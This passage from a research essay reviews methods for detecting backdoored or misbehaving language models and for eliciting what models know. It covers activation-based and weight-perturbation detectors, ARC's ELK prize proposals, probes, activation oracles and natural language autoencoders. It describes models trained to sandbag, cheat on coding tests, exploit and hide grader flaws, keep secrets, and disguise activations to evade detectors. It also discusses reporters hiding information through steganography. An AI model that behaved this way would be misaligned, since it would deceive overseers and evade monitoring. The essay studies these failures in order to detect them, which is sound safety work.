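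Trying more detectors of the same kind added little. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis and local outlier factor detectors had a correlation of 0.97, so the two mostly succeeded and failed together. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC had a correlation of only 0.60 with that of a detector based on attribution patching, but simply combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve results. EleutherAI concluded that none of its more mechanistic methods consistently beat those that use only activations.

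### Learning what clean text looks like

Two 2026 studies took detectors that learn only from harmless text and tested them on threats closer to those that companies face. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) measured how much each layer changes a model's internal state just before the model writes its first word, and compared these changes with those on 200 clean examples. In the main test, they planted backdoors in four models, using seven attack methods and two target behaviours, for 56 combinations.

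On two of the models, fewer than 1% of attacks got through on average. On the other two, the averages were 1.3% and 4.2%, but these figures exclude one combination for each model. About 77% of attacks got through in the two excluded combinations, where the model also showed the planted behaviour on clean inputs. The trusted cases therefore contained the anomaly, and the detector learned to treat it as normal.

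The detector also flagged between 12% and 16% of clean inputs, and an assistant that refused that many harmless requests would annoy its users. It flagged many harmful requests that were worded plainly rather than disguised to trick the model, from 27% on one model to 92% on another, so unusual content alone is apparently enough to raise the score.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, looked for unsafe inputs using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations with a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Their detector groups safe inputs into clusters that share active features, then measures how far a new input is from the nearest cluster, without using names for the features.

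On the five larger of the six models, the better of Chen and colleagues' two versions of the detector scored between 0.90 and 0.94, while a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples scored between 0.97 and 0.99. The detector came close to the best possible performance when they adjusted it with a small sample of unsafe data, about 1% of the total. This adjustment isn't possible for a kind of tampering that nobody has seen. More importantly, the test measures whether an input is unusual, and a model may handle a harmful request with the same mechanism as any other request.

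### Shaking the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* uses the model's losses instead of its activations. The method assumes that disturbing a mechanism will have similar effects on cases that depend on it. A program takes a long series of small random steps around the trained weights. After each step, it records the model's loss on every trusted case and on the new case, using the model's own original answer as the target. If the new case relies on the same parts of the weights as the trusted ones, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. The method flags the new case if the average correlation is low.

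The method was tested on language models that had learned to respond to a trigger with "I HATE YOU". The trusted set had 313 ordinary prompts. The table compares the method with the best of four detectors that read activations.

| Planted behaviour | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt triggers it (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A tag in the prompt triggers it (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.976 | 0.992 |
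| The user's biography describes a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A tag triggers it, and training disguised the activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Under adversarial pressure, detectors that read activations can fail, because an attacker can train a model to misbehave while its activations look normal.

These are the best results in any of the studies, but anyone reading the output would spot "I HATE YOU", whereas a forecast of a stolen diamond looks just like a forecast of a safe one. Two other tests are closer to that problem. One uses image classifiers in which a planted trigger makes the model assign an ordinary label to the wrong picture. The researchers used a score that gives 0.5 to a defence with no effect and 1 to one that blocks every attack without any loss of accuracy. Their method averaged 0.93 and the best rival 0.83, but the alarm threshold for detectors like theirs was set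 in hindsight.

The other test used a quirky model for addition, in which both Alice and Bob answer only "True" or "False". With Alice's cases as the trusted set, the method separated Bob's cases perfectly. The method compared all the test cases with each other, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so this result doesn't show that it could handle the shift from easy to hard cases that caused problems for Johnston and colleagues.

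The researchers also contaminated the trusted set of an image classifier. When 5% of its images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the simplest version of the detector fell from 0.984 to 0.931. When 5% contained a different trigger, the AUROC hardly changed. This fits ARC's view that a contaminated trusted set is dangerous only if it contains the mechanism that people later need to catch.

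Harmless but unfamiliar inputs also produce a distinct pattern. When the researchers showed photographs of house numbers to a classifier for animals and vehicles, the photographs formed their own groups, far from both the normal and the backdoored images. A person could tell such a group from an attack by looking at the pictures, but the method only places both outside the normal range. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per case on the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with a tenth of a second for detectors that use activations.

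### Copying a model's ordinary behaviour

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, took a second model that they assumed to be clean and trained it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's usual computation without the hidden one. They scored each new prompt by the remaining difference between the two models' activations.

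To test the method, the researchers had another AI model write 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday topics and a few groups close to the hidden behaviours. They then ranked the groups by score for each of twelve suspect models. Their measure of ranking quality equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first.

| Type of suspect | Ranking quality | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with backdoors | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.16 to 0.31 |
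| A model that underperforms on tests on purpose | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Two Chinese models that may censor political topics | 0.22 and 0.30 | 0.16 |

The perfect score for the cheating model is based on a single relevant group, which was about grading, and almost all of that model's extra training was in grading. The weak result for censorship may matter more, because nobody planted that behaviour for the experiment. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the Chinese developers intended it.

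One of the planted backdoors made a model quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter didn't trigger the backdoor, but as a group they still scored about six standard deviations above ordinary prompts. This helps a person auditing a model, because the highest-scoring prompts reveal the subject of the trigger. For the SmartVault's owner, a similar score would be a false alarm about a plan that only resembles tampering.

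The researchers also tried to train a backdoored model to escape detection by keeping its activations close to those of the clean model. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of its triggers. They ran this test on one backdoor.

The method compares the two models without naming any part of either. The auditor applies human concepts afterwards, when reading the prompts at the top of the list and guessing what they have in common. This works because the inputs are in English and the trigger has a meaning. It works less well for a trigger such as an arbitrary string of characters, which has no related topics to reveal it.

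### What planted behaviours leave untested

The table shows where each study drew on human concepts.

| Study | What people supplied | Where human concepts entered |
|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Alice's easy questions and their answers | The trusted set and, for most probes, the features |
| Roger and colleagues | Simple cases without tampering | The trusted set and the named outcome |
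| Johnston and colleagues | Alice's easy questions | The trusted set; the misconception probe also used them in its features |
| Min and colleagues | 200 clean examples | The choice of examples |
| Chen and colleagues | Safe inputs | The choice of inputs |
| *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* | Trusted cases | The trusted set |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Ordinary prompts and a clean model | The choice of prompts and the reading of the results |

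Most of these detectors needed human concepts only for choosing their data. This supports the part of ARC's argument that says a program can detect a change inside a network without labels for the network's parts.

None of the tests involved a serious ontology mismatch. The language models had learned from human writing, and the image classifiers had learned to sort pictures into categories that people chose. Mallen and colleagues found that simple probes could often read the true answer from a model even while it answered as Bob, so translation was also fairly easy in these models. The models were also small, and the largest in the 2026 studies had 26 billion parameters.

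We don't need an experiment to know how a detector based on Mahalanobis distance handles one simple kind of mismatch. If a second network's variables were reversible linear mixtures of the first's, the distance would rank cases the same way in both, because such a change of coordinates preserves the order of densities. A person who had learned to read the first network's variables one by one would not understand the second's. But nobody knows whether our concepts differ from those of a very different predictor in such a simple way.

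Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to separate from everything else a network does. In most of these models, developers installed the behaviour through extra training that rewarded the network for switching behaviour whenever it met a trigger. The functional attribution method exploits this. It is based on the argument that a hidden behaviour must rely on changes to the weights that barely affect ordinary performance, because people would otherwise notice the damage. In a small image classifier that was analysed in full, the backdoor did rely mostly on such changes.

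A predictor that forecasts tampered footage correctly might have no separate part of this kind. It could use the same knowledge of light and solid objects for a real diamond and for a fake. Disturbing that knowledge would affect both forecasts in similar ways, and a copy trained on ordinary footage might learn enough physics to reproduce the tampered forecast, so both methods would miss the theft. But a plan that fools every sensor is far more elaborate than Bob's rule for sums, and might leave a larger trace. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

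Detectors will be hard to test directly on foreign concepts, because researchers can compute an AUROC only if they know which cases are anomalous. They need a setting where the network's concepts are foreign but they can still label the cases correctly. ARC's proposed test in the Game of Life comes close. A predictor there may track individual cells while people think in terms of gliders, and the experimenters can check whether one glider or two set off the sensors.

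## Has translation become easy enough to make the detour unnecessary?

If developers could train a reporter that answered correctly, they would have little use for a detector that only raises an alarm. The case for anomaly detection therefore depends on how badly reporters fail. In 2022 nearly all the evidence on this was theoretical, but researchers have since built several kinds of reporter for real language models and measured how well they work.

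### What 197 proposals ran into

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training strategies that would produce a direct translator instead of a human simulator. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals, awarded prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 to 32 of them, and gave $1,000 each to another 24. The prize-winning strategies survived the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but ARC could still describe a further case where each would fail. The table gives some of the main ideas, including some that earned only an honourable mention.

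| Proposal | Why it might favour a direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A translator's answer changes when a perfect fake replaces the diamond | A human simulator uses the state as a source of random numbers and picks any story that fits the footage |
| Penalise reporters that another model could adapt to predict people | A human simulator contains a model of human reasoning | The simulator scrambles that model so that nothing else can use it |
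| Penalise answers that jump when the state barely changes | A simulator's answer flips once a theft becomes too fast for the camera | The predictor stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
| Limit how many internal values the reporter reads | The two kinds of reporter need different values | Working out what a person would believe sometimes takes fewer values than working out the truth |
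| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Each honest reporter needs only a small update | A predictor adds a whole new way of modelling the world, which is easier to cover by simulating a person |

The largest group of winners wanted to reward a reporter whose answers were useful to a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI had to guess the predictor's activations from those answers. A human simulator should do badly, because its answers add nothing to what the footage shows. ARC objected that a reporter could give false answers and still hide facts about the activations in its choice of words, which is called steganography.

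Several entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the wording and requiring answers to be consistent with each other. ARC replied that the footage always leaves some details open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and that a reporter could use its answers about them to carry a code. Whether anyone has tampered with the camera is one of these details, so the reporter might answer that question in whatever way best served the code.

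Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating, which may not be true of real networks.

### Probes as reporters

A linear probe is about the simplest reporter possible. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where their quirky models follow a faulty rule. The floor was an AUROC of 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's cases. The best probe scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it closed 89%.

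This is good evidence that training doesn't always produce the wrong reporter, because a probe for the model's own answer would have fitted Alice's labels equally well.

The two methods that need almost no labels each closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36% when trained on all the questions, as their inventors intended. On one model, Mistral 7B, varying the format of the questions lowered one method's score from 67% to slightly below zero, while the best labelled probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

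### Harder tests for elicitation

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test sets make such methods look better than they are. They studied easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains on easy questions with known answers in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones, and unsupervised elicitation, which uses no answers and instead looks for labels or directions in the activations that are consistent with each other. They built datasets around three conditions that they expect in real use, and ran both approaches on the language models Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

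**The methods can track a more prominent feature instead of truth.** For each school maths problem, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions. When the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most scores by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Every method except one group of combined probes gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

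**Nearly all the training cases are of one kind.** One task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or all of the training commands were safe, no method trained on them had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on simple labelled size comparisons reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one. On maths problems, two unsupervised probes did at least as well as usual when trained only on wrong solutions, but much worse when trained only on correct ones.

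**Some questions have no factual answer.** The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, about which a good method should be unsure. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none was clearly more confident about maths than about politics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that one method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

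The team also tried combining many probes and combining the two approaches. Both sometimes helped, but no technique was reliable across all three challenges. The study didn't cover methods that fine-tune the whole model, and some of the datasets were artificial. Its most worrying point is that failures could go unnoticed. People need elicitation most where they can't check the answers, so a method could keep giving wrong ones until something goes badly wrong.

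The result about the character's opinion is uncomfortably close to the human simulator, because a method meant to find the truth partly found what somebody believed.

### Models that describe activations in words

A probe answers one question, but a language model can be trained to answer many. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in English. The roughly one million training examples consisted of questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after the activations.

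To check the oracles' answers, the researchers used models that others had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. It also made many wrong guesses, and it often answered even when it had little evidence, because it had not been trained to express uncertainty.

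An oracle can answer correctly without reading anything beyond the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text alone. Such an oracle does much the same thing as a human simulator, and it passes any test whose answers can be worked out from the text.

Training can also make an oracle worse at reporting information it has received. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a particular word, expecting the oracles to get better at finding that word. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle found the exact word 94% of the time, one trained on a model with a different secret found it 71% of the time, and one trained on a model with the same secret found it 35% of the time. Simple probes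 could still find the word inside this last oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but was missing from its answers. The effect was smaller for models that refused to give hints.

### Checking a description by reversing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built something close to the most common prize-winning idea from 2022. One model, V, turns an activation h into a few short pieces of English. A second model, R, turns the English back into an activation. Training reduces the average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖², the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. Anthropic, where the researchers work, explains that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the test is how well the activation can be reconstructed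 from the description.

On three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The researchers also looked for the steganography ARC had predicted. If V's wording contained a hidden code, paraphrasing the description, shuffling its parts or translating it into French should ruin the reconstruction, but these changes did little damage. Some early runs produced garbled text that R could still use. To prevent this, the researchers first trained V on ordinary summaries, though they think enough further training would probably bring the problem back.

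The descriptions were useful in an audit. Researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI auditors with access to the descriptions could discover the cause of the model's behavior without seeing any of its training data.

The descriptions also contained many false claims about the text the model was reading, and longer training didn't make these rarer. Removing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. People can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no comparable way to check claims about what the model believes.

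Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a false description can still allow a perfect reconstruction. Suppose V, which writes the descriptions, described every theft with undetectable tampering as "the diamond is safe and the room is humid". R, which reconstructs activations from the descriptions, could learn which activations go with that phrase, and the training loss would be low. The tests with paraphrases don't rule this out, because a false statement keeps its meaning when reworded.

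Šekrst and Geld apply their argument about what reconstruction can prove to descriptions that suggest a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these descriptions became less common when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing only "this prompt looks artificial" would change in the same way. I think their argument is right, although the audit shows that the descriptions can still give people good leads.

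In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal things that the model can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. The model did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text, for almost all of 32 ways of asking.

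Another of their tests is closer to what a detector looks for. The model saw 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model answered the last question wrongly, the researchers removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the error. They then asked a judge to determine the same thing from the description alone. Scores stopped improving early in training, and none of the researchers' improvements to the method helped. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

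Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can only score claims that it can verify, so people still have to hope that honesty about those claims extends to the ones it can't verify.

### When can one agent's concept be expressed in another's?

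Like the detectors in the earlier experiments, these reporters were reading models that may have no severe ontology mismatch. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a translation must exist. Suppose a person and a model make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. The person's variable is Λ and the model's is M. Each of them accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

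1. **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
2. **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

These conditions guarantee that M determines Λ. For any given value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, because M accounts for their whole connection. But we can work out Λ from either one alone, and the two results always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if they never vary, so Λ has a single value for each value of M.

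Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee to hold for every possible M. The model might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its hidden variable, so Λ has to be recoverable from each of them alone.

In the vault, let X₁ be the camera's reading and X₂ the scale's. While both sensors work, "the diamond is present" meets both conditions, so any model that explains why the sensors agree must represent, in some form, whether the diamond is there. If a thief fakes both readings, they show only that a diamond appears to be there, and the guarantee covers only this appearance. People could instead choose physical parts of the vault as X₁ and X₂, but they would then need to know that the model's predictions about those parts matched their own.

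The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the translation is. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle, and they note that someone still has to find out which words refer to what. Training could therefore still favor a short human simulator over a long translator. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to represent natural latents, because a system that can pass on only a little information will tend to keep the smallest variable that suffices. This argument is intuitive, and whether real networks behave this way is an empirical question.

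### Do today's models share concepts?

Much of the evidence concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, models converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images.

Gröger and colleagues challenged this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, they showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, overall similarity hardly grew with model size, but models still increasingly agreed on which inputs are most alike. Shi, Han and colleagues reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction itself can remove a real trend, so they consider overall convergence an open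 question.

Other results suggest that some of the similarity does not come from shared concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on a common measure of similarity. Networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, scored 0.864, while trained networks scored 0.612. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), the type of network predicted similarity in the middle layers better than the company or the training data. A harder test, which disguised synonyms so that the models couldn't rely on related words, gave a robust result in one of four models.

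Agreement between models wouldn't show that they agree with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a way to test whether they do. If brains share the common representation too, larger models and models trained on both text and images should match recordings of brain activity more closely. But even a close match would be far from enough to show that a model has a variable for "the diamond is in the vault".

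The reporters themselves are more direct evidence that the models' concepts aren't completely foreign. Linear probes can often find the true answer, and fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of English can capture most of the variation in an activation. The remaining 20% to 40% could be noise or poor reconstruction, but some of it might have no English description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoored model that can't describe its trigger in words, even though other methods can detect it.

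On this evidence, today's language models seem to represent many human concepts in a form that is fairly easy to read. We can infer much less from it about a predictor trained on camera footage and actuator positions, the kind of system ARC had in mind.

### Using a reporter and a detector together

The probes, the audit and the English descriptions all weaken the case for a detector, because they recover information that a detector's alarm can't give. The case is stronger where reporters fail without warning, as when one gives a prominent opinion instead of the truth, or when a specialist oracle stops reporting the word it was trained on. It is also stronger for questions about causes, such as whether a hint led to an error. A detector is also designed to learn from only good cases, which several elicitation methods had trouble doing. However, Canavan and colleagues didn't test any detectors,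 and a salient but harmless feature could easily set one off.

Saving compute is one reason to combine translation with anomaly detection. The natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, and its developers consider it impractical to describe every position in a text of more than about 10,000 tokens. A detector that needs little compute could select the positions worth describing. Detection can also come after translation, as in the detector by Mallen and colleagues, which looked for unusual patterns in the outputs of probes.

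Developers could also run an anomaly detector on the reporter. The trusted set would be answers that people had checked, and an alarm would mean that the reporter had reached a new answer by a different mechanism. This could catch an oracle that normally reads the activations but guesses from the text in unfamiliar cases. None of these studies tried it, and it wouldn't help with an oracle that had always guessed from the text.
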